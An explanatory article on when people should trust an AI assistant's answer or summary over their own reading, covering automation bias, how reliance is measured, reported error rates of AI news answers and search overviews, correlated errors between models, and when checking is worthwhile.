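# Trusting AI answers over one's own reading of a situation

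## What does it mean to trust an AI answer over one's own reading?

People give AI assistants a lot of material they have read or could read themselves, such as messages, news articles, contracts, and records of a quarrel. Sometimes the assistant's summary contradicts the person's own reading, meaning the view they formed directly from the material or would have formed by looking at it. The person then has to choose between them. Psychologists and engineers were studying this kind of choice decades before ChatGPT, first with autopilots and plant controls and later with software that advises doctors and judges.

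Suppose Joan has a thread of forty emails with Peter, a colleague of several years, about a budget she is late in finishing. Peter writes that her spreadsheet belongs in a museum and asks whether she is waiting for the currency to change. Joan reads this as friendly teasing. Then she pastes the thread into an assistant to get a list of the missing figures. The assistant begins its summary by remarking that Peter's tone is hostile and that she may want to keep a record. Joan rereads the thread, is now hurt by the museum remark, and answers Peter coldly. She has adopted the assistant's reading in place of her own. Whether she was right to do so depends on what Peter meant, which the example leaves open. He may have been joking, or he may have been angry for weeks and Joan may have missed it because she likes him.

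### Trust and reliance

An onlooker has seen only that Joan relied on the AI, though in everyday speech we would say she trusted it. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose definition many later studies borrow, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude: the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Trusting an AI answer therefore means believing that the AI will get this kind of question right. Reliance is behaviour, so Joan relies on the summary when she adopts its answer, whatever she would say about trusting it.

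Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a chain that they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow, but any of these steps can fail. An operator may trust a controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a machine they distrust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who distrusts software that predicts reoffending after a bad experience with it, but still bases a sentence on it because there is no alternative or to share the responsibility. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but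 decides that following the advice is still the best option. Joan could say in a survey that she has little faith in AI on questions about people, and then follow its answer one evening when she is tired and has a reply due.

A questionnaire about trust is a weak guide to what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between participants' questionnaire answers about relying on an AI and how often they followed its advice, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation between people. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students voiced low trust in AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily because asking it was socially easy. They voiced high trust in human experts but relied on them little.

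An older experiment shows the gap more starkly. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students do a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target and watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could err and that the gauges and the map were always right. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and the average student followed 3.92 of the six. Yet when asked afterwards, the students underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions had been correct when the true figure was 94%.

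Skitka's group called this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. The bias also includes missing a problem because the aid did not announce it. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students who had it missed 2.44 on average, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. Students with the aid still did better across all 100 events, responding correctly to about 89, compared with about 84 for the others. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals.

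Trust still affects what people do. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose a series of cases, first alone and then with a simulated AI's suggestion, and rate their trust after learning the right answer each time. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% at lower trust. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct ones, compared with 40% otherwise. Both high and low trust can lead to mistakes, which is why a trust score cannot by itself establish good judgment, as *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) notes in a review of questionnaires. Assessing someone's judgment also requires knowing how often the AI was right.

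### When either view can be wrong

Joan can be right or wrong about Peter, and so can the summary. Her choice of which to trust decides the outcome in two of the four possible cases, those where one is right and the other is wrong.

| Joan's first view | AI summary | If she adopts the summary | If she keeps her own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Right: a useful correction | Wrong: underreliance |
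| Right | Wrong | Wrong: overreliance | Right: she resists an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Overreliance means adopting wrong AI answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones in favour of one's own wrong view. If Peter was teasing, Joan's cold reply came from overreliance. If he was angry, dismissing the summary would have been underreliance, and possibly the worse mistake.

Researchers do not agree on how to score the bottom row, where the person was wrong before the AI gave its answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found about ten that used an older scheme, which counts every final agreement with a wrong AI answer as overreliance. Another ten or so used a newer scheme that leaves the bottom row out, because only the third row shows someone giving up a correct view for a wrong one. The difference can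 mislead readers, since a study using the older scheme can report a lot of overreliance among people who would never have known the answer.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how often the AI is right on the kind of question at hand. It is judged over many cases, so a single bad outcome doesn't show that the trust was miscalibrated. Suppose that AI summaries of tone are right three times in four when they conflict with Joan's reading, and that she can't tell which ones are right. It is then sensible for her to follow them, even though they will mislead her one time in four. Likewise, heavy use alone doesn't show whether trust is calibrated. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that use, acceptance or delegation count as calibrated only when compared with evidence of how well the system performs.

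### How researchers score reliance

To tell which row of the table a case falls in, an experimenter needs to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. So the participant usually answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis found a version of this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they examined.

Schemmer and colleagues compute two rates from these records. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

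Some invented numbers show what the rates pick up. Joan judges 40 email threads, teasing or hostile, and the people who wrote them have said what they meant. On her own she gets 26 right. The AI gets 30. They disagree on 20 threads, of which the AI is right about 12 and Joan about 8. After seeing the summaries, Joan switches on 9 of the 12 and keeps her own view on 2 of the 8:

relative AI reliance = 9 / 12 = 75%

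relative self-reliance = 2 / 8 = 25%

Joan's final score is 29 out of 40, an improvement of three. She switched to the AI's answer on 75% of the threads where it was right and also on 75% (6 of 8) of those where it was wrong, so her switching had no connection with who was right. She would have done slightly better by copying the AI every time. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would miss this and conclude that the AI helped her.

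A second reader, Ruth, starts from the same first answers and also switches 15 times, but on all 12 threads where the AI is right and only 3 where it is wrong. Her rates are 100% and 62.5%, and she finishes with 35. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) centres on the distinction between reliance, which it defines as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and the ability to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, which it treats as a separate source of loss. Joan and Ruth followed the AI equally often, so Ruth's six-thread lead comes entirely from being better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

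Neither rate means much alone, because someone who always copies the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, while someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Ruth meets this standard, but Joan misses it by one thread because she corrects the AI's errors on two threads and wrongly rejects its correct summary on three.

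Their own experiment also shows why it is useful to measure behaviour directly. About 200 online volunteers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier on reviews chosen so that the advice was right half the time. With the advice alone, they switched to a correct answer in 30% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept a correct answer in 72% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Another group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the classifier. Their rate of switching to a correct answer was higher, at 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while their rate of keeping a correct answer was about the same, at 69%. Average trust, on a seven-point scale, was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a researcher using only the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting had no effect.

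The procedure has drawbacks. People judging those reviews alone did little better than chance, so some of the correct answers they kept were lucky guesses. Answering first also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people may cling to an answer they have committed to, which would make reliance look lower than it is when advice comes straight away. The procedure also requires someone to know the right answer, which is easy when an experimenter commissioned the fake reviews but hard when the question is what Peter meant. Outside the laboratory, even the basic record is missing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that logs of real chats preserve what users say next but mostly not their private beliefs or later decisions.

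### From autopilots to fluent prose

The vocabulary for trust in AI comes from research on machines that did one job. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and abuse is the automation of a task by designers or managers without regard to how it affects the people left in charge. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms. When a dangerous condition is rare, most alarms from even a good detector will be false, and operators learn to ignore them.

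Seven years later Lee and See traced both misuse and disuse to a mismatch between trust and what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and sailed off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Because trust can be too low or too high, Lee and See proposed matching it to the machine's capability rather than simply raising it. They also proposed, in a point that bears directly on Joan, that trust should have functional specificity, meaning that it attaches to a particular function of a system and not to the system as a whole. For example, a pilot can trust an autopilot to hold altitude while doubting its ability to land.

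Machine learning then turned the automated source into an adviser, which predicts or recommends while a person decides. Researchers borrowed the three-step procedure from psychologists who study how people take advice from one another. When the answer is a number, they calculate the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. But the adviser still covered a narrow subject, such as reoffending or hotel reviews, and its output was a label or a score.

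A chat assistant answers every kind of question in the same box and the same assured prose, which makes functional specificity much harder to keep. Joan may have watched the assistant correctly find missing budget figures twenty times. The twenty-first time, it lists the missing figures and judges Peter's tone in the same paragraph, and nothing in the wording marks the change from one kind of question to the other. Irlenbusch notes that conversational systems also add interactivity, social presence and human-like cues to the older problems of accuracy and opacity. Such cues may affect how people respond to software. In 2004, Lee and See cited experiments in which dominant people liked software that told them what they should "definitely" do, while submissive people preferred a "perhaps".

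Talking with an AI can change people's minds. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants said whether they approved of an expert's position before and after talking with an AI. The AI's warmth and how much it tailored its replies varied between versions. In every version, between 38% and 44% of participants went from approval to rejection. Trust in the AI's competence modestly predicted this change, but the other kinds of trust measured did not.

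Joan also has no equivalent of the gauge that Skitka's students could check and knew to be accurate. She can check the summary only against her own reading of the same forty emails, which the summary has put in doubt. She did at least read the thread first. Many people paste in a text they have not opened, and some who have read it adopt the answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Someone who goes straight to the summary has no first answer to record, and so can't notice a disagreement. If Peter thanked Joan warmly in the thirty-first email and the summary leaves that out, she is in the position of Skitka's students when the aid gave no alert, but without a gauge to check.

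## How often are AI answers and summaries wrong, and can a reader tell?

Joan can't look up how often an assistant misjudges the tone of an email, because only the sender knows what he meant. Several groups have tested AI answers to news questions and web searches, which are easier to score because someone can find the right answer. The main error rates they reported range from 9% to 45%, and much of that difference comes from what each group counted as an error.

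### What three large tests measured

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the answers with the BBC in May and June 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one. They called an issue significant if it materially damaged the answer, which for accuracy meant that it could mislead the reader.

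An answer could be counted in the 45% without containing anything false. The most common problem, found in 31% of answers, was sourcing, which meant that the links did not support the claims or that there were no links. Much of this came from Gemini, which had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. The test may have made Gemini look worse. Each broadcaster began its questions by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster in its text while linking to another source or to nothing. The graders also worked for these broadcasters, which have an interest in getting credit for their work. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%. The overall accuracy figure of 20% is therefore a better guide than the 45% to how often a reader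 would end up believing something false, though it leaves out some answers that mislead by omitting context.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's own evaluations, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance, but the smaller drop in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o in both rounds, and the assistants have changed since then.

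In April 2026 The New York Times published a test of Google's AI Overviews, the short AI-written answers that appear above search results. The startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. But readers would have found it harder to check the answers by clicking the links, which failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. Together, these figures mean that about 54% of all answers were both correct and fully supported in October, and about 40% in February.

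Google replied that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA's makers kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, which pushes the error rate up. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI model, which can make mistakes too. These are good reasons not to treat 9% as the error rate for everyday searches, but they cast less doubt on the trend, since Oumi used the same benchmark in both months.

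A third test, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used real searches. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had an AI model compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited. Two people rechecked a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with the model on 98.

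The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these, 7.0% of all claims, appeared on no cited page. The audit's label for them is "omitted", meaning absent from the sources. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its own source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with one another.

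Many of the unsupported claims may be true. The software could not read social media pages, and if those pages supported every claim they could have, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. Weather queries also inflated the figure, because the forecast had often changed by the time the software visited the page.

### Why the figures don't line up

Suppose an overview gives the right opening year for a museum but links only to a travel blog that never mentions it. Oumi would score the answer as correct, Xu and colleagues would count an unsupported claim, and an EBU journalist would probably mark a sourcing problem. If the overview and the blog both give the same wrong year, Oumi would score an error, but Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported.

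The error rate depends as much on whether one counts claims or whole overviews as on the standard used to judge them. In the audit, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim, because an average overview contains about 13 claims.

| Test | What one case is | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, all criteria | A news answer | Any significant issue, including poor links | 45% |
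| EBU, accuracy only | A news answer | A fact or quotation wrong enough to mislead | 20% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | An answer to a SimpleQA question | A wrong answer by the benchmark's key | 9% |
| Xu and colleagues, by claim | One claim in an overview | No clear support on the cited pages | 11% |
| Xu and colleagues, by overview | A whole overview | At least one such claim | 58% |

The rate also depends on which questions are asked. Not counting sourcing problems, the EBU's graders found significant issues in 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The same assistants would have scored much better on a set with more questions like the World Cup one.

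Results also depended on the questions in tests from the second half of 2026. In August, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question concerned a Russian attack on a monastery in Kyiv. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) explains that pro-Kremlin accounts had blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The Decoder had found that the Oumi analysis lacked a comparison with how well people would do using ordinary search. The NPR test supplies one, but only for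 propaganda. In the same week, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave it misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims online, in some cases after it had published its own articles on them.

### How a summary misleads

A reader can sometimes suspect an error without opening a source, because the answer contradicts itself or something displayed next to it. When asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and then gave the date of his death. The Star reported that a man in Toronto searched for news of Hulk Hogan's death and got an overview denying any credible reports of it, directly above a headline about the death.

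Omissions are much harder to spot. In the EBU test, ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source listed 219 events, but its researchers had enough information to study only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. Leaving out the 29 turned a finding of 86% into one of 11%. Both numbers in the answer came from the source and the sentence makes sense, so a reader would have to open the source to learn that anything was missing.

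AI summaries can also overgeneralise a finding by leaving out its limits. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for three changes: a result about a specific group became a statement about a whole category, a past-tense result was put in the present tense, or a finding became a recommendation. For example, one trial concluded that two particular weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added the word "safe", which had no basis in the original conclusion.

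Three of the newer models, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the wording of the request. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with experts' summaries from a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation compared with a plain request for a summary.

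Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as going beyond the original even if it only changed "was associated" to "is associated", which few readers would call an error. They also didn't check whether the broader claims were true, only whether they went beyond the original. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. Among the tested models, summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in how broad their claims were.

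A reader who knows about clinical trials might notice that the dulaglutide summary gives no dose or duration. But they would need to read the original to tell whether the researchers made the sweeping claim themselves or the summary introduced it.

AI answers can attribute accurate quotations to the wrong person. ChatGPT attributed a description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to Volodymyr Zelensky, but the speaker was Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. The article ChatGPT cited had the right name, so anyone who opened it could have caught the mistake. To other readers the quotation would seem natural, since a president might well say it. The same error could be serious in a summary of a quarrel. If Joan's thread had included a third colleague and the summary had attributed that person's complaint to Peter, Joan would have blamed Peter for something he didn't say.

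AI answers can also lose a source's tone, which is the error closest to Joan's problem. A Radio France columnist joked that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could now provoke hostility and shame. A listener would have heard the joke, but Perplexity used the column in an otherwise factual answer about why people hate Tesla, with no sign that it was satire. On another question, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment about Elon Musk as a factual source, but it kept a lewd pun that might have made a reader wonder whether the segment was serious. If Peter's museum remark was a joke, a summary that paraphrases it as criticism of Joan's spreadsheet removes the evidence that he was joking.

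A reader can catch contradictions and outdated facts without the source, and sometimes a misplaced joke. A missing fact, a missing limit on a finding or a quotation attributed to the wrong person usually shows up only when someone compares the summary with the original. Xu and colleagues likewise note that a reader who sees only the overview cannot detect claims that contradict a cited page. Joan is better able than most readers to spot such errors, because the original is forty emails she has already read.

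### Right once and right every time

People often judge an assistant by trying it a few times, which can make it seem more reliable than it is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the models attempted them repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

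Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. This is easy to forget when the first answer is good. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so for some of them a single success is very weak evidence of consistency.

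These rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, much as SimpleQA's makers did. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who asks only about text would probably see fewer errors. Text answers can still be inconsistent. The Star notes that Google can give an accurate answer to a search and an inaccurate answer to the same search seconds apart. Someone who searches once sees only one of these answers and has no reason to suspect that the other exists.

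### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

Suppose Joan checks ten of her assistant's answers. If one answer in five is wrong, she has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If one in a hundred is wrong, her chance is about 10%, so she will probably find nothing and may conclude that checking is a waste of time.

Journalists in the EBU test reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. If one answer in five contains an error, a reader has to check about five answers to find one, and if the rate is one in a hundred, about a hundred. Few people would keep that up for ordinary questions, and checking seems less worthwhile as the assistant improves. When people stop checking, each remaining error is more likely to go unnoticed, though there are fewer of them.

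The wording of AI answers gives readers little warning of errors. Refusals to answer fell from 3% in the BBC's first test to 0.5% in the later one, and the graders complained that the answers rarely expressed uncertainty.

An assistant's good record can also make people doubt themselves when they disagree with it. One broadcaster in the EBU test asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini replied that no such thing had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Someone who knew the assistant was wrong half the time would dismiss this answer. But if it were wrong only once in a hundred answers, the same person might reasonably doubt their own memory and give up a correct belief that could have exposed the error.

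## When is it reasonable to defer to the AI?

When Joan disagrees with an assistant that is usually right, she has some reason to doubt both herself and the assistant. Which reason is stronger depends on how often each is right about questions of this kind.

### When the person and the AI disagree

Take a question with two possible answers. The AI is right about such questions with probability a, and the person with probability h. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They can disagree in two ways. Either the AI is right and the person is wrong, which has probability a(1 − h), or the person is right and the AI is wrong, which has probability h(1 − a). Once they have disagreed, the chance that the AI is right is the first probability as a share of the two together:

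chance that the AI is right = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

Suppose Joan thinks a museum opened before 2000, and a search overview gives a later date. The overview is right 91% of the time, as Google's were in Oumi's February test, and Joan is right about such dates 70% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, only the overview is right on 273 and only Joan is right on 63. So the overview is right in 273 of 336 disagreements, or about 81%. This is lower than 91% because Joan's disagreement is some evidence that the overview is wrong, but she would still do better to accept the overview's date.

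Joan should keep her own reading of Peter's remark about her spreadsheet. She has heard him insult everyone's spreadsheets over lunch, while the assistant has only read forty emails. Suppose the assistant judges Peter's tone correctly 60% of the time and Joan 80%. Over 1,000 remarks, only the assistant is right on 120 and only Joan is right on 320, so the assistant is right in about 27% of their disagreements.

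If Joan had also used the 91% figure for Peter's tone, the formula would have given the assistant a 72% chance of being right, and she would have followed it. An AI's average accuracy can therefore lead a careful person to the wrong choice. She needs to compare its accuracy on this kind of question with her own. The formula gives more than one half whenever a is larger than h, so the rule for a single disagreement is to follow whichever is more accurate on such questions.

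Whether it is reasonable to defer also depends on which answer the AI gives. Suppose only one in ten of Peter's emails is hostile, and the assistant correctly classifies 80% of the hostile ones and 80% of the friendly ones. In 100 emails, it will label 8 of the 10 hostile emails and 18 of the 90 friendly ones as hostile. Only 8 of those 26 warnings (31%) are correct, compared with 97% of its "friendly" verdicts. The operators Parasuraman and Riley described had the same problem with alarms for rare dangers.

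A person's accuracy also varies from question to question, and their confidence is a rough guide to it. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used data from crowdworkers who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two models from 2024, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. When the worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the rule chose GPT-4o's answer about 92% of the time, while the workers chose it 70% of the time. Following the rule would have raised the workers' accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. The workers, unlike the rule, could read the model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

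### When both make the same mistake

We naturally feel surer when an AI agrees with us. Joan is right to feel this way if her errors and the museum overview's are independent. Both are then right 63.7% of the time (0.91 × 0.70) and both are wrong 2.7% of the time (0.09 × 0.30), so an answer they share is about 96% likely to be correct.

But suppose Joan learned many of her museum dates from the same travel sites that the overview draws on. She and the overview are each as accurate as before, but they are now both right 68% of the time, so they are also both wrong more often.

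| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63.7% | 68% |
| Only the overview right | 27.3% | 23% |
| Only Joan right | 6.3% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 2.7% | 7% |
| When they agree, the answer is right | 96% | 91% |
| When they disagree, the overview is right | 81% | 92% |

When Joan and the overview share errors, an answer they agree on is about 91% likely to be right, which is no better than the overview's answer alone. Her disagreement is also less informative than before, because she now rarely knows something that the overview gets wrong.

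People and language models seem to share some errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested both on the same everyday reasoning problems and reported that changing a single word could make both more or less accurate. The overlap depends on the subject, though. Kong and colleagues estimated that crowdworkers already had about 20% of the AI's evidence in mathematics, 4% in physics and almost none in moral reasoning.

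The overlap is large in Joan's case because she and the assistant read the same emails. Suppose a curt sign-off from Peter makes her slightly uneasy, and the summary then cites it as a sign of hostility. She may count one sign of trouble as two. Kong and colleagues call this correlation neglect. In their model, a weak AI that mostly repeats what a person already knows can make that person less accurate than they would be alone. The crowdworkers, however, did not ignore the overlap completely, and on average the AI helped them a great deal.

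A second AI is a limited check on the first because AIs tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If two assistants are each right 91% of the time and err independently, an answer they agree on is 99% likely to be right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, that likelihood falls to about 93%.

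*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Some of the shortfall probably came from weaker models outvoting the best one, but a vote of 15 reasonably good models that made independent errors would have been nearly perfect.

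Two AI models can agree and both be wrong, even if they are more accurate models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of benchmarks, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, and more often when the models were more accurate. Asking the same model again may not reveal the error either. In a small comparison on hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that most mistakes shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude models were answers that each model gave consistently. A second assistant is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because then at least one of them must be wrong.

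### When an answer is worth checking

Joan doesn't have to choose between the two answers straight away. She can look at the museum's website or ask Peter what he meant. Without a check, her expected loss is the chance of an error times the loss it would cause. A check removes the part of that loss that it would catch, but it takes time. She should therefore check when

chance of error × loss from the error × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

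Suppose Joan reads in an AI overview that the museum is open on Mondays. This has a 9% chance of being wrong, a wasted trip would take 90 minutes, and checking the museum's own website would reveal an error 95% of the time. Checking saves her 0.09 × 90 × 0.95 = 7.7 minutes on average and takes about a minute, so it is worthwhile. If she were only curious about the opening hours and an error would waste two minutes, the same check would save about ten seconds, and she would do better to accept the answer.

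It is easy to forget to consider how likely a check is to catch the error. If Joan asks a second assistant that would repeat the mistake 80% of the time, the check saves only 1.6 minutes. Rereading Peter's emails may be a poor check for a similar reason, since the summary has primed her to look for hostility. Asking Peter can give her information that isn't in the thread.

The rule also applies to Joan's own reading. In the earlier example, she would be wrong about Peter in 27% of her disagreements with the assistant. If overlooking real anger would lead to 200 minutes of repair work, and a five-minute call would reveal it 80% of the time, the call saves about 43 minutes of repair work on average. She should trust her own reading over the summary and still phone Peter.

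Checks also vary in thoroughness. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a version of the rule for choosing between them: a stronger check is worth using only if the additional errors it catches would have done enough harm to justify the extra effort. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the result of a quick check can determine whether to do a thorough one. The best policy is to accept the answer if the result is reassuring enough, reject it if the result is bad enough, and check thoroughly if it falls in between.

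*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a sensible person would keep looking for errors in an AI's draft. In one example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with the consequences of missing it takes 600. Checking is then worthwhile as long as the AI's drafts are wrong more often than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85% of the time. While the error rate stays above this threshold, a better AI saves time but does not reduce errors in the finished work, because the person checks less as the AI's record improves.

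In Lijo's model, people lose more time by trusting the AI too much than by trusting it too little. Someone who believes the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true value can lose 33.5 minutes per task in this example, counting the later consequences, while someone who believes it is ten times the true value loses about 7. The figures depend on assumptions about how quickly people find errors, but overtrust led to less checking and at least as many missed errors under every assumption Lijo tried. Justifying a decision to stop checking also takes a lot of evidence, since a person would need to examine 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

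### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Suppose Joan can't reach Peter, and the assistant is better than she is at judging tone. She could adopt its answer and set her own impressions aside, or treat the answer as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else she knows. Philosophers have argued about this choice for years, mostly with doctors and priests in mind.

Linda Zagzebski defended the first option in the 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, borrowing from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. An epistemic authority is someone who is more likely than you to reach the truth on a subject. Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) says that an authority's belief gives you a reason that replaces your other reasons rather than being added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. According to the review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews,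 the view also requires that you have this reason whatever the authority believes. If the assistant were an authority on tone for Joan, she would have to accept its answer of "hostile", just as she would have had to accept "friendly".

Raz bases his argument for preemption on track records. If I am wrong more often than the authority, and I give its view extra weight but still sometimes overrule it, then I am wrong as often as the authority when I side with it, and as often as I was before, which is more often, when I overrule it. So I would do best never to overrule it. Raz adds the condition that no other relevant information is available.

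In the forty email threads from the start, Joan and Ruth each overruled the assistant on five. Joan was right on only two and would have done better by copying the assistant, while Ruth was right on all five. Overruling a better source improves accuracy when one is right in more than half of those cases, so Raz's argument applies to Joan but not to Ruth.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, makes Ruth's case in general terms. Following an authority except when one knows it is wrong gives better results than always following it, but one can only spot the exceptions by using the background knowledge that preemption sets aside. Lackey also points out that the track-record argument doesn't require people to replace their own reasons with the authority's word, because they will reach the same answers if they treat that word as evidence that always outweighs their own reasons.

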